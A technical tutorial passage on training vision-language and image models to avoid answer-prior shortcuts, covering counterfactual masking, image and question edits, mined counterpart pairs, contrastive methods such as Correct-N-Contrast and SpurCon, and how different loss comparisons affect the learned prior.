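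Suppose the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8 when shown only the banana. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) revises CSS to give the masked copy a soft label of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for "yellow" and zero for every other answer. The 2020 version used hard labels, deleting "yellow" from the correct answers if the model ranked it among its top few, which often left no correct answer. UpDn can train on labels that sum to less than 1 because it scores each answer separately. A softmax model's probabilities must sum to 1, so it would need an extra "none of these" option.

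The revision also masks any object whose box overlaps a masked one by at least 60% (the shared area divided by the combined area). Detectors often draw several boxes around the same object, and an unmasked second box around the banana would leave the evidence in place.

CSS masks words in a similar way. It scores the words by their gradients, exempts the opening words such as "what color", and replaces the top-scoring word with a placeholder. To set the label, the model answers a version of the question that keeps only the opening words and the word that was masked. Masking one word worked better than masking several, and the best results came from choosing with equal odds whether to mask objects or words. The labels for masked words are less convincing than those for masked objects, because someone who sees a yellow banana and is asked for the colour of an unnamed thing could sensibly say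 "yellow".

### What masking gains, and what the labels do

On the shifted test VQA-CP v2, CSS raised UpDn's accuracy only from 39.68% to 41.16%, but it raised that of LMH, which is UpDn with a correction for the answer prior, from 52.45% to 58.95%. Most of LMH's gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose by 14.6 points, compared with 2.7 points on "other" questions. After retraining on VQA v2, LMH scored 59.91% with CSS and 61.64% without it. On GQA-OOD, the benchmark that separates rare from common answers, the revised CSS raised UpDn's accuracy from 42.90% to 44.40% on rare answers but lowered it from 49.45% to 47.26% on common ones.

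Some of this pattern may come from the labels, because they change the answer prior. Suppose a model ignores the image and always gives "yellow" 0.9 and "green" 0.1. Each masked copy of a yellow banana then gets a label of 0.1 for "yellow", and each masked copy of a green one gets 0.9 for "green". Over 90 yellow and 10 green copies, both answers average 0.09. Adding the originals brings the averages to 0.495 for "yellow" and 0.095 for "green", so the odds of "yellow" drop from 9:1 to about 5:1 even though the model never used an image. The label for the green copies is also wrong, because the masked picture no longer contains a green banana.

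A model that already uses the shortcut will choose poor masks. If it ignores the image, every gradient is zero and all the shares are equal, so with a shortlist of nine objects, CSS would mask an arbitrary six. If the model instead relies on the fruit bowl, CSS may mask the bowl, leave the banana in view and teach the model that this yellow banana is not yellow. The shortlist limits the damage because it depends on the words rather than on the model. That may be why accuracy fell as Chen, Yan and colleagues lengthened it from 9 to 27 objects. The symptom of this failure is that random masks of the same size work as well as the chosen ones.

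Even with a perfect mask, the label "not yellow" gives the model no information about what a green banana looks like. The model can fit the label by lowering all its scores whenever an object seems to be missing. Its confidence on masked images then falls as intended, but its paired accuracy on real yellow and green bananas does not improve.

### MUTANT: edits with a definite new answer

In *MUTANT*, Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) edited pictures and questions by rules that usually produce a definite answer. They generated about 679,000 edited examples, or mutants, from the VQA-CP v2 training set, an average of 1.5 per original.

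*Object removal* (159,899 mutants) cuts objects out of the photographs along outlines that people had already drawn. An inpainting network then fills each hole so that its outline does not reveal what was there. If the question or the answer names an object, removing $m$ of its $n$ instances changes the answer to "How many" from $n$ to $n-m$. A "yes" becomes "no" only when no instance is left. The program also removes objects that the question does not mention, which leaves the answer unchanged.

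*Colour inversion* (30,759) replaces the red, green and blue values of the object's pixels with their opposites, which turns a yellow banana blue. The program also inverts the colour named in the old answer and uses the nearest named colour as the new label. Gokhale and colleagues avoided choosing realistic colours because knowing that bananas can be green would have leaked information about the test set. The rule is imperfect because a mid-grey object stays grey and the label depends on the colour's name rather than on the pixels.

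The other mutants change the question. *Negation* (237,611 mutants) turns "Is this chair broken?" into "Is this chair not broken?" and swaps "yes" and "no". *Word substitution* (146,814) replaces an object's name with that of a similar object absent from the picture, so "Is the lady holding the baby?" becomes "Is the cat holding the baby?" and the answer is "no". *Word masking* (104,666) hides the name of an object. When an edited question has no exact answer, its label is a broad category such as "color" or "number", or "can't say". Only 28% of the mutants change the picture, and fewer than 5% change a colour.

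MUTANT also adds three components to training. One moves the model's representation of the input towards a vector for the meaning of the correct answer. Another predicts the question type and rules out answers that do not fit it. The last, pairwise consistency, trains the model so that its answers to an original and its mutant differ as much as the two correct answers do.

The full method raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 39.74% to 61.72%. Gokhale and colleagues also trained both base models on the mutants without the extra components, which helps separate the effect of the data from that of the losses.

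| Training | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, original data | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 |
| UpDn, with mutants | 50.16 | 61.45 | 35.87 | 50.14 |
| UpDn, with mutants and extra components | 61.72 | 88.90 | 49.68 | 50.78 |
| LXMERT, original data | 46.23 | 42.84 | 18.91 | 55.51 |
| LXMERT, with mutants | 59.69 | 73.19 | 32.85 | 59.29 |
| LXMERT, with mutants and extra components | 69.52 | 93.15 | 67.17 | 57.78 |

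For UpDn, the mutants account for 10.4 of the 22 points gained and the extra components for 11.6. This split is approximate because no run used the extra components without the mutants. On "other" questions, which are the hardest to answer through shortcuts, the mutants added about 4 points to each model. The extra components then added 0.6 points for UpDn and subtracted 1.5 for LXMERT, so they seem to have helped mainly on yes/no and number questions. The full method also lowered accuracy after retraining on VQA v2, by 0.9 points for UpDn and 3.9 for LXMERT.

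### Whether the mutants rebalance the answers

If the mutants even out the answers within each question type, a model could score higher on VQA-CP without making better use of the image. Gokhale and colleagues plot the most common answers to "How many", "What sport" and "What color" questions, and the mutants leave the frequencies of these answers close to the training prior, apart from the new category labels. The plot does not cover yes/no questions, where negation must change the prior.

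About 183,000 of the roughly 438,000 training questions (42%) are yes/no questions. The 237,611 negated questions are probably enough to give each of these one counterpart, even though some ask about colours. If questions with an opening such as "Is there a" have 90 "yes" answers and 10 "no" answers, negating each question once adds 10 "yes" and 90 "no" answers, which makes the prior even.

Yet a slightly longer version of the shortcut still works. A model can answer "yes" by default and "no" whenever the question contains a negation, and be right 90% of the time without the image. A negated question shares the original's opening words but not its full wording, so it is a counterpart only for a model that uses only the opening words.

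The results also suggest that the new prior accounts for part of the improvement. With the full method, UpDn answered 88.90% of the yes/no questions correctly on the shifted test but 82.07% on VQA v2. LXMERT scored 93.15% and 89.01%. The models were trained separately and tested on different sets, so these figures are not strictly comparable. But a tendency to guess the rarer answer would make a model more accurate under a shifted prior than under an ordinary one, while better use of the image is unlikely to. The gain of about 4 points on "other" questions is better evidence that the mutants helped.

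Editing questions worked better than editing pictures on this test. The full method with LXMERT scored 64.85% with only picture edits, 67.92% with only question edits and 69.52% with both. Picture edits scored higher than question edits only on number questions, and by less than a point.

### Masking without changing the label

Some methods hide part of an image and keep the original label. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for object recognition, using subset-selected counterfactual augmentation. If a model recognises swans only by their heads, hiding the head and keeping the label "swan" teaches it to use the neck and wings as well. The edited image is a positive rather than a counterpart, but the experiments help show how to choose which part to hide and what to replace it with.

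The method divides the image into regions and masks them one at a time, each time choosing the region whose removal most favours a competing class over the correct one. It trains on the masked image only if the correct class's lead has shrunk and the model still answers correctly. It fills the masked regions with a blend of a low-frequency version of the image, a blurred version and the mean colour, because black patches, noise or foreign backgrounds can distort the image's meaning.

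Chen, Chen and colleagues compared ways of masking on a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, using a classifier on top of CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions. Ordinary training gave 89.50% accuracy. Masks based on Grad-CAM, a gradient method related to the scores in CSS, gave 89.14% when they targeted a competing class. Masks from the region search gave 91.14%, and adding the blended filling raised this to 92.74%. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of the same kinds of object, the accuracies were, in the same order, 60.94%, 60.90%, 62.59% and 67.97%. The filling mattered at least as much as the choice of mask on these images. Training took 1.54 times as long as usual.

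For a skewed question, this approach can backfire. Suppose a model uses both the question's wording and the banana's colour. Hiding the banana reduces the lead of "yellow" over other answers, but the model still answers "yellow" because of the wording, so the image meets both conditions. Training on it rewards the model for saying "yellow" when no banana is visible. Keeping the label is safe only when the rest of the image still determines the answer, as a swan's wings do.

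### Repainting with generative models

Current image editors can repaint a single object on instruction, such as turning the yellow banana green without changing the kitchen. How often they succeed depends on the property being edited. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, used Gemini to edit images for a test set. Two annotators answered the question for each image without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept an image only if both annotators gave that answer and approved the image's quality.

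They accepted 510 of 936 edited images, or 54.5%. The rate was 90.2% for the shapes of traffic signs and 88.9% for the colours of animals, but only 50.6% for the direction an object faces, 38.5% for the relative position of two objects and 36.4% for the number of an animal's legs. Wang and colleagues suggest that image generators favour familiar configurations, so the editor may have its own prior, although the rejects also include blurred and ambiguous images. Colour questions such as the banana's are among the easier cases.

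Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, edited images for training without human annotators. They started from 5,079 multiple-choice questions about images. For each question, a vision-language model chose a wrong option that a single local edit could make true and wrote an instruction for that edit. An image editor then made the edit, and a vision-language model checked the result. The editor returned 4,396 images, and 2,959 pairs passed the check. Editing took about 17 hours and cost about 643 yuan, or 0.22 yuan per accepted pair.

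The checking model saw the original image and the instruction along with the edit, so it knew what to look for. This makes its check a weaker test than the one by Wang and colleagues' blind annotators. A better plan for the edit can prevent some errors. *VisualFLIP* (2026) prompts for the new answer, a list of everything that must stay the same and a reason why no smaller change would do.

Sun and colleagues used 2,365 of the pairs to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small vision-language model, to imitate a teacher model. Paired accuracy on the 594 held-out pairs rose from 47.64% to 60.61% after training on the original images alone, and to 59.12% after training on both images of each pair. Adding a loss term for how the teacher's answer probabilities change between the two images raised it to 65.82%. The edited images helped here only when the loss compared them with the originals, whereas MUTANT's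 data helped under an ordinary loss. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which result is typical, so a developer with edited pairs has reason to test both kinds of training.

### Cheaper edits and human edits

For some questions, counterparts can be made without a generative model. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) flips images horizontally, which swaps the answers "left" and "right". The new label is certain and the image is about as hard to interpret as before, though any writing in it is mirrored. Flipping doesn't work for questions about an object's colour, such as a banana's, because it leaves the colour unchanged.

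Language models can also edit questions reliably. For *V-SEAM* (2025), GPT-4o rewrote yes/no questions about images, and manual checking removed fewer than 1% of the results. Wang and colleagues rejected 45.5% of edited images, although the two checks applied different standards. As with negation, a rewritten question differs in wording from the original, so it can't show whether the model uses the image.

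People can make the edits by hand, as annotators have done for text by rewriting passages until the label changes. They can judge whether the new answer is right as they edit, but they are slow, and few can repaint a photograph convincingly. Their time is probably better used to check generated images and build the test set.

### When the editing trace becomes the new cue

Edited images tend to differ from photographs in texture, sharpness or size, and a model can learn to use the difference. Suppose a developer repaints all 90 yellow bananas green and all 10 green ones yellow, then adds the results to the training data. The 200 images are split evenly between the two answers, so the wording no longer helps. But 90% of the untouched photographs show yellow bananas and 90% of the repainted images show green ones. A model that detects the repainting can be right 90% of the time without reading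 the colour, and its loss is 0.325, the same as the blind model's on the original data.

This failure shows up as high paired accuracy on edited pairs without a matching gain on pairs of real photographs. Edited images can also be easier for reasons unrelated to editing traces. Before any training on the pairs, Qwen3.5-4B answered 61.95% of Sun and colleagues' original images correctly and 79.46% of the edited ones. It could not have learned the traces from this data, so a likelier explanation is that the editor draws the new evidence large and clear, or that the checking model rejected the subtle cases. Success on such images may not extend to harder ones, such as a photograph of a small banana in a dark kitchen.

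To remedy this, Wang and colleagues send the unedited images through the same generator, with instructions to reproduce them, and shrink all images to the same size. Editing images without changing the answer also helps, as when MUTANT removes an object that the question doesn't mention. Repainting some yellow bananas in another shade of yellow would have the same effect. Neither remedy works if some answers occur only in edited images. In Wang and colleagues' direction task, every object facing up or down comes from an edit, so a classifier could still use any trace that survives regeneration to narrow down the answer.

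### A checking routine

These checks catch different failures, and the cheapest come first:

1. **Label a random sample blind.** Have two people answer the question for each edited image without seeing the intended answer or the original. If they find no errors in 300 images, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Check each kind of edit separately, since success with colours says little about counting.
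2. **Check where the image changed.** The automatic test in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) outlines the target object and requires enough change inside the outline and little outside it. This catches an editor that turns the banana green and also redecorates the kitchen.
3. **Look for traces.** Train a small classifier to tell edited images from unedited ones. If it succeeds, tabulate the answers separately for the two groups within each cue. The traces are harmful to the extent that the two tables differ.
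4. **Train a new cue-only model on the enlarged data.** Give it the full question, including any negation. For perfectly balanced yellow and green bananas its loss should be about 0.69. If it stays near 0.325, the edits have left a shortcut in the wording.
5. **Compare the masks with random ones.** Train again with the same number of randomly chosen objects masked and everything else unchanged, much as Shrestha and colleagues did with irrelevant image regions. The chosen masks should give the larger gain.
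6. **Ask about something the edit did not touch.** Sun and colleagues put an unrelated question to both images of a pair. A model that changes its answer about the kitchen table because the banana is green has learned to react to the edit itself.
7. **Test on real photographs.** Collect natural yellow and green bananas, keep them out of training and measure paired accuracy. Compare the model with one trained for just as long on the original data with the answers reweighted to the same balance, so that a gain from rebalancing doesn't pass for better use of the image.

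## Finding counterparts among existing examples

If a dataset already contains photographs of green bananas, a developer can pair them with photographs of yellow ones instead of recoloring images. Real photographs have no editing traces, and people have already labelled them. Choosing which examples to pair is difficult because the choice determines which features a model must use to tell them apart.

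### The complementary pairs of VQA v2

Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2 by having people choose the counterparts. For each question in the original VQA dataset, they took the vector for its picture from the second-to-last layer of an image classifier and found the 24 pictures with the closest vectors. An annotator saw these pictures with the question and its answer, and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For example, "What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if the picture shows a woman. Ten other people then answered the question for the chosen picture, and their most common answer became its label. This produced about 195,000 counterparts for training and 93,000 for validation.

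The pairs made the answers more varied, raising the entropy of answers within a question type, averaged over types, by 56%. Training on them with an ordinary loss also helped a little. HieCoAtt, an attention-based model, answered both members of a pair correctly in 13.5% of cases after training on the original data and 17.7% after training on the balanced data. The share of pairs for which it gave both pictures the same answer fell from 59.9% to 49.4%.

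Some skew by question type remained after balancing, however. Agrawal and colleagues report the accuracy of always giving the most common training answer for the question's type. On yes/no questions, this scores 71.31% on the original dataset and 64.42% on VQA v2. On "other" questions, it scores 8.86% and 8.76%, so balancing made almost no difference there.

One reason is that annotators most often failed to find a counterpart where the skew was strongest. Suppose they start with 90 yellow and 10 green bananas, find a green counterpart for only 9 of the yellow ones, and find a yellow counterpart for every green one. The result is 100 yellow bananas and 19 green ones, so answering "yellow" is still right 84% of the time. Another likely reason is that annotators needed only a different answer, and when the original answer is rare, the easiest different answer to find is usually a common one.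 Agrawal and colleagues also point out that the training and test data went through the same process, so the same skew remained in both and models could still benefit from relying on it.

### Selection rules, worked on six questions

Without annotators, a program has to choose counterparts by rule. The table shows six made-up training examples and an ordinarily trained model's answer to each. Example 1 is the anchor.

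| No. | Question | Picture | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What color is the banana? | Green banana in a shop | green | yellow |
| 2 | What color is the banana? | Yellow banana in a shop | yellow | yellow |
| 3 | What color is the banana? | Half-ripe banana in a kitchen | yellow | yellow |
| 4 | What color is the bus? | Yellow bus | yellow | yellow |
| 5 | What color is the grass? | Green lawn | green | green |
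| 6 | Is the banana ripe? | Same picture as 1 | no | yes |

The rules select different negatives for this anchor, and some of them are easy to tell apart from it without looking at the banana.

| Rule | Negatives for example 1 | What is enough to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, different answer | 2 and 3 | The banana's colour, or the setting for 3 |
| Same opening words, different answer | 2, 3 and 4 | The word "bus" for 4 |
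| Same picture, different answer | 6 | The question |
| Same question, picture swapped within the batch | Question 1 with the lawn from 5 | The missing banana |
| Same model answer, different correct answer | 2, 3 and 4 | The word "bus" for 4 |

Only example 2 isolates the colour. A program can find it by selecting candidates with the same question but a different answer, then choosing the one whose picture is closest to the anchor's in some embedding (a set of vectors in which similar inputs lie close together). Without the check on answers, the closest pictures to a yellow banana would mostly be other yellow bananas.

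Goyal and colleagues measured how often automatic rankings put the picture a person had chosen from the 24 candidates in the top five. Ranking by closeness did so 42.84% of the time, compared with 20.79% for a random order. Ranking by how little probability a VQA model gave to the original answer was barely better than chance, at 21.65%. A model trained on the annotators' choices reached 43.39%. The test measures agreement with one person's choice, and several of the 24 pictures may have been valid counterparts. The results give some support for ranking by closeness but don't show that the top-ranked picture has a different answer.

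Kant, Moudgil and colleagues (2020), in *Contrast and Classify*, combine several rules for choosing examples. They want a model to give the same answer when someone rephrases a question, so their positives include paraphrases. Each negative has a different answer from the anchor and belongs to one of three types: the same picture with another question, a similar question, or any other example. They measure question similarity with a language model's sentence vectors and draw each negative's type at random, with set probabilities. They expect the mix to make the model keep information from both the picture and the question. For a skewed answer prior, the similar questions are the useful type, because a model can reject a negative with the same picture from its wording. Whether the similar questions isolate the evidence depends on the similarity threshold, since a loose one also admits questions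 that are not close counterparts.

### An ablation of the choice of negatives

The revised version of CSS, the masking method, also includes contrastive training. Chen and colleagues choose a positive at random from the examples with the same question type and the same answer as the anchor. For about 1% of examples in VQA-CP v2 there is none, so the anchor serves as its own positive. They then use four negatives:

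- the positive with its key objects masked
- the positive with its key word masked
- a real example with the same question type but a different answer
- an example whose picture they have replaced with another from the batch

Masking the positive instead of the anchor makes the negatives more varied, because the anchor gets a new positive in each pass through the data. It also makes each negative a close match for the positive, since the negative is a masked copy of it. If the anchor is the green banana and the positive is the green lawn, the model has to place the banana closer to the lawn than to a copy of the lawn picture with the grass masked. The word "grass" appears in both the positive and the negative, so it doesn't help the model tell them apart.

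Chen and colleagues compared these choices on VQA-CP v2, with LMH as the base model. Every row includes cross-entropy training on masked copies. CL is an earlier contrastive method that uses masked copies of the anchor as negatives.

| Negatives in the contrastive loss | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.54 | 83.37 | 52.57 | 48.97 |
| Masked copies of the anchor (CL) | 59.78 | 83.85 | 53.12 | 49.00 |
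| Real example and swapped picture | 60.74 | 89.49 | 52.05 | 48.06 |
| Masked copies of the positive | 61.13 | 90.09 | 53.48 | 48.06 |
| All four | 61.66 | 90.20 | 54.42 | 48.69 |
| All four, plus CL | 61.36 | 89.03 | 53.65 | 48.98 |

Using masked copies of the positive instead of the anchor raised accuracy by 1.35 points, although CL differs in other ways, including its choice of positives. The real example and the swapped picture, which need no editing, did almost as well as the masked copies, which is encouraging for mining. But they were only tested together, so the table doesn't show whether the real example or the arbitrary picture was responsible.

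The differences are also small and come from runs with a single random seed. Most of the improvement is on yes/no questions, where a model can gain accuracy on VQA-CP by guessing the rarer answer, and none of the choices improved "other" questions by more than 0.03 points. One result, however, suggests that the model learned more than just to reverse its guesses. After retraining on VQA v2, where the prior doesn't change, the version with all four negatives scored 80.05% on yes/no questions, compared with 73.69% without the contrastive loss.

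### Using a classifier's mistakes to infer the cue

The rules so far depend on knowing the cue, which in VQA means the wording of the question. In many image datasets nobody has recorded it. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, rely on the fact that an ordinary classifier tends to learn the shortcut, so its predictions can stand in for the missing cue labels. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, has photographs of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background (water or land) matches the bird 95% of the time. The method works as follows:

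1. **Train an ordinary classifier** with cross-entropy and record its prediction $\hat y$ for each training example. Clustering the vectors from its last hidden layer is an alternative, and gave better results.
2. **Choose an anchor** with correct label $y$ and prediction $\hat y$, such as a waterbird on land that the classifier calls a landbird.
3. **Draw positives** with the same label but a different prediction, such as waterbirds on water.
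4. **Draw negatives** with a different label but the same prediction, such as landbirds on land.
5. **Train a new model** on a weighted sum of a contrastive loss over these examples and ordinary cross-entropy.

The first classifier must not fit its training data too well. If it predicts every training label correctly, no two examples have the same prediction but different labels, so steps 3 and 4 yield nothing. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by using strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or stopping training early.

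The measure of success is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. A group is a combination of label and cue, such as waterbirds on land. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. In CelebA, the task is to predict whether a celebrity has blond hair, and only 6% of the blond celebrities are men. In CivilComments, the task is to predict whether a comment is toxic, and the cue is mentions of demographic identities. JTT trains a second model on data that repeats the examples the first model got wrong. Group DRO uses true cue labels to focus training on the groups with the highest loss.

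| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6 (97.3) | 47.7 (94.9) | 58.6 (92.1) |
| JTT | 83.8 (89.3) | 81.5 (88.1) | 69.3 (91.1) |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5 (90.9) | 88.8 (89.9) | 68.9 (81.7) |
| Group DRO, with cue labels | 89.9 (92.0) | 88.9 (93.9) | 69.8 (89.0) |

On the two image datasets, Correct-N-Contrast came close to the method that is given the cue. On CivilComments it did no better than JTT and lost ten points of average accuracy.

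Most of the gain comes from how the examples are selected. When Zhang and colleagues kept the contrastive loss but chose positives and negatives by label alone, as in supervised contrastive learning, worst-group accuracy was 62.3% on Waterbirds, no better than ordinary training, and 61.5% on CelebA. When they used their own positives but required only that negatives have a different label from the anchor, accuracy was 82.2% and 79.2%. The full method, which also requires negatives to have the same prediction as the anchor, reached 88.5% and 88.8%.

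Errors in the inferred cue do serious harm when exceptions are rare. In a test with coloured digits, 99.5% of the training digits had the usual colour for their class. Zhang and colleagues used the true colours as cue labels, then replaced a share of them at random. Worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% with no noise to 76.5% with 1% noise, 61.3% with 10% and 53.2% with 25%. The early drop makes sense because 1,000 digits include only 5 true exceptions, while 1% noise affects about 10 labels, so most of the apparent exceptions are false. JTT's accuracy fell further, from 78.4% to 43.6%.

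This family of methods avoids cue labels only in the training data. Zhang and colleagues note that it still uses them on a validation set to choose settings. The method also assumes that every group occurs at least once in training.

In visual question answering, the model's answer groups together examples with different questions, such as the banana and the bus in the worked example. Requiring the same question as well would remove the bus. If the suspected cue is in the wording, a cue-only model seems a safer stand-in than an ordinary classifier, because it can't memorise the green bananas.

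### Inferring the cue from a few labelled examples

An expert can often recognise a cue that nobody has recorded. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to label cues in medical images, such as a chest tube on an X-ray, which can indicate a collapsed lung that doctors have already treated. An expert picks 10 images for each combination of diagnosis and cue. A pretrained encoder turns these images into vectors, and the average vector for each value of the cue serves as its prototype. Every other image gets the cue label of the closer prototype, with no training.

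SpurCon then uses these labels to choose positives. Images of the same patient with the same diagnosis but a different cue get a weight of 4, those that also share the cue get 2, and images of other patients with the same diagnosis get 1. All images with a different diagnosis are negatives. In a test on artificial images with known cues, worst-group accuracy was 60.3% with equal weights and 80.7% with the graded weights. Raising only the weight for pairs that differ in the cue gave 78.5%, so that change produced most of the gain.

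On real data, much of the benefit came simply from knowing the cue. The table compares three classifiers that start from the same pretrained vectors.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | ISIC 2020 (skin cancer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 58.1 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
| Classifier reweighted by inferred groups | 79.4 | 71.0 | 58.6 |
| SpurCon | 87.1 | 73.0 | 65.0 |

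On CheXpert, reweighting added 35 points, and contrastive training added only 2 more. The gain on ISIC 2020 is larger but less certain, because the smallest test group has 27 images and each one changes that group's accuracy by 3.7 points.

The inferred labels are also least reliable in the groups that matter most. For CheXpert, the method separated images with and without medical devices well overall, with an AUC of 97.3% (the chance that it ranks a random image with a device above one without). Yet it placed 344 training and validation images in the group with a device but no disease, when the true number was 221, so at least 123 of the 344, over a third, were wrong. Nadir and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the labels for ISIC 2020. With 20% of the inferred labels wrong, worst-group accuracy fell to 54.7%, below that of the reweighted classifier with its original labels. When using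 such a method, a few hours of an expert's time would be most useful for checking a sample from the smallest inferred groups by hand.

Other encoders can help find the exceptions when no expert is available. Li, Liu and colleagues (*Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, 2026) split each class using several pretrained encoders, flagging examples that lie closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of their own. They keep a flagged example only if it is also an outlier in the model they want to correct and shrinking the differences between the two parts of the split moves it back to its own class. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.27% with splits from the model's own vectors and 89.06% with the other encoders added. It fell to 75.28% when random splits of the same size replaced the encoders' splits.

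Li and colleagues use the selected examples to resample the data for retraining the final layer, without contrastive pairs. Their method scores only slightly above Correct-N-Contrast's 88.8% on CelebA, but its lead is larger on Waterbirds (93.11% against 88.5%) and CivilComments (80.52% against 68.9%). These comparisons are not like-for-like, because their method selects examples and retrains on the validation split. Its exceptions could probably also serve as counterparts, but Li and colleagues did not test that.

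### False negatives

A false negative is a supposed counterpart for which the anchor's answer is also right. The half-ripe banana in the worked example is a false negative if "green" is an acceptable answer for it. Training on a false negative pushes apart two examples that should be close, or lowers the score of a correct answer.

Rules that don't check the answers produce many counterparts with the same answer as the anchor. If a program swaps in another banana picture at random, "yellow" remains correct for 90% of the yellow anchors. If it picks a random picture from the batch instead, the problem is worst for questions about common things. When half of the pictures show a person, half of the swaps for "Is there a person?" leave the answer unchanged. People make this mistake too, and 9% of the pairs in VQA v2 have identical answers.

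Looking for the closest counterparts increases the risk of false negatives, since nearly identical pictures are more likely to have the same answer. A low temperature in the contrastive loss makes these errors worse. At a temperature of 0.1, a false negative with a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor has about seven times the weight of a true counterpart with a similarity of 0.7.

VQA provides ten human answers per question, so a program can discard any pair where more than one person gave the anchor's answer for the negative. The program should merge synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa" before comparing answers. For datasets with a single label per example, it helps to check a random sample of the closest pairs by hand.

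### Missing counterparts and overused ones

Some cues have no counterpart in the data. Goyal and colleagues found that when annotators could not choose a picture, it was often because the object was so small that similar pictures didn't contain it, or because the required answer was rare, as with the banana. A longer list of candidates might solve the first problem, but they doubt that any picture in their collection would change the answer to "Is the woman flying?". You can find these cases before training by tabulating the answers for each cue. Broadening the cue from "banana" to "fruit" will produce more matches, but the model can then tell many of the pairs apart by the name of the fruit.

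Rare answers cause a different problem when counterparts exist but are few. With 90 photographs of yellow bananas and 10 of green ones, giving each yellow banana a green counterpart uses every green photograph nine times per pass. Over 30 passes, the number Chen and colleagues used in training, each green photograph appears 270 times. Although 900 different pairs are possible, the model can memorise the ten green photographs.

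Correct-N-Contrast also draws its counterparts from a small pool. If the first classifier gets an anchor right, all of that anchor's positives and negatives come from examples the classifier got wrong. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, so if the mistakes are exactly the 5% with the unusual background, about 240 images provide the comparisons for all the others.

High paired accuracy on the training pairs but much lower accuracy on held-out pairs indicates memorisation. The simplest remedy is to limit how often each rare example appears, even if this leaves many common examples unpaired in each pass. Random crops make the photographs harder to recognise by their backgrounds, but they don't add examples of other green bananas.

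### When to mine and when to edit

It is best to choose between mining and editing separately for each cue. Mining suits cues for which both answers occur in many different photographs. It is also better for questions about numbers and positions, which image editors often fail to change correctly. Editing suits cues with few or no real counterparts, especially when the answer depends on a colour, which editors change fairly reliably.

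Mined pairs may differ in setting, and edited pairs may contain traces of the edit. Using both makes each accidental difference less useful to the model. The combination also performed best in Chen and colleagues' comparison, though only by half a point over masked copies alone.

The rare photographs should go to the test set first. If there are only ten photographs of green bananas and five go into the test set, only five are left to mine for training. In that case it makes more sense to repaint yellow bananas green for training, and to look for more real green ones to enlarge the test set, since five pairs are too few to measure anything precisely.

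## Losses that compare answer scores

After finding a counterpart, a developer has to decide which scores the loss should compare. For example, if a yellow banana and a green one are both paired with the question "What color is the banana?", the two images and two possible answers give four scores. The table shows these scores for a made-up model that has learned the 90/10 prior and has begun to use the colour in the image. The prior raises the score of "yellow" by ln 9, about 2.2, relative to "green" on both images. The evidence in each image adds 1 to the score of its correct answer.

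| Image | Score for "yellow" | Score for "green" |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana | 2.2 + 1 = 3.2 | 0 |
| Green banana | 2.2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

A row comparison is between the scores of different answers for one image. A column comparison is between one answer's scores on different images. A pairing comparison is between the total score for the correct pairing of images and answers (3.2 + 1) and the total for the swapped pairing (2.2 + 0).

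### What each comparison does to the answer prior

Write the score of answer $a$ for input $x$ as

$$s_a(x) = b(c,a) + g(x,a)$$

where $b$ depends only on the cue $c$ and the answer, and $g$ is the evidence from the whole input. Let $x$ be the green banana, $x'$ the yellow one, $a$ the answer "green" and $a'$ the answer "yellow". The row comparison for the green banana is

$$s_a(x) - s_{a'}(x) = [b(c,a) - b(c,a')] + [g(x,a) - g(x,a')]$$

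The column comparison for "green" is

$$s_a(x) - s_a(x') = g(x,a) - g(x',a)$$

and the pairing comparison is

$$[s_a(x) + s_{a'}(x')] - [s_{a'}(x) + s_a(x')] = g(x,a) + g(x',a') - g(x,a') - g(x',a)$$

The $b$ terms stay in the row comparison and cancel in the other two. The consequences below are derived from these formulas and are not reported findings.

The logistic function $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ turns a difference into a probability. In the "green" column the difference is 1, so the model assigns a probability of 0.73 to the green image as the match for "green". The pairing difference is 2, which gives 0.88. In the green banana's row, "green" trails "yellow" by 1.2 and gets a probability of only 0.23. The model therefore ranks the two images correctly but still answers "yellow" to both, so its paired accuracy is zero. The answer changes to "green" only when the evidence exceeds ln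 9 ≈ 2.20, or 4.60 with a 99/1 skew.

Column and pairing comparisons therefore strengthen the evidence but leave the learned prior in place. This is still useful, because when the evidence contributes nothing to the score, a column comparison pushes it up by 0.5 whatever the skew, while ordinary cross-entropy on the 90/10 data pushes it up by 0.18 on average. But the column comparison's push weakens as the evidence grows, and falls to 0.1 by the point where the answer flips. A model can also widen the gap in the "green" column by lowering the score for "green" on the yellow banana, which doesn't help it answer correctly on the green one.

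A row comparison over both members of the pair changes the model's prior preference for "yellow". The green banana lowers this preference by 0.77, and the yellow banana raises it by 0.04. Because the pair contains each answer once, training keeps reducing the preference until it is gone. A developer could get the same rebalancing by reweighting the original examples.

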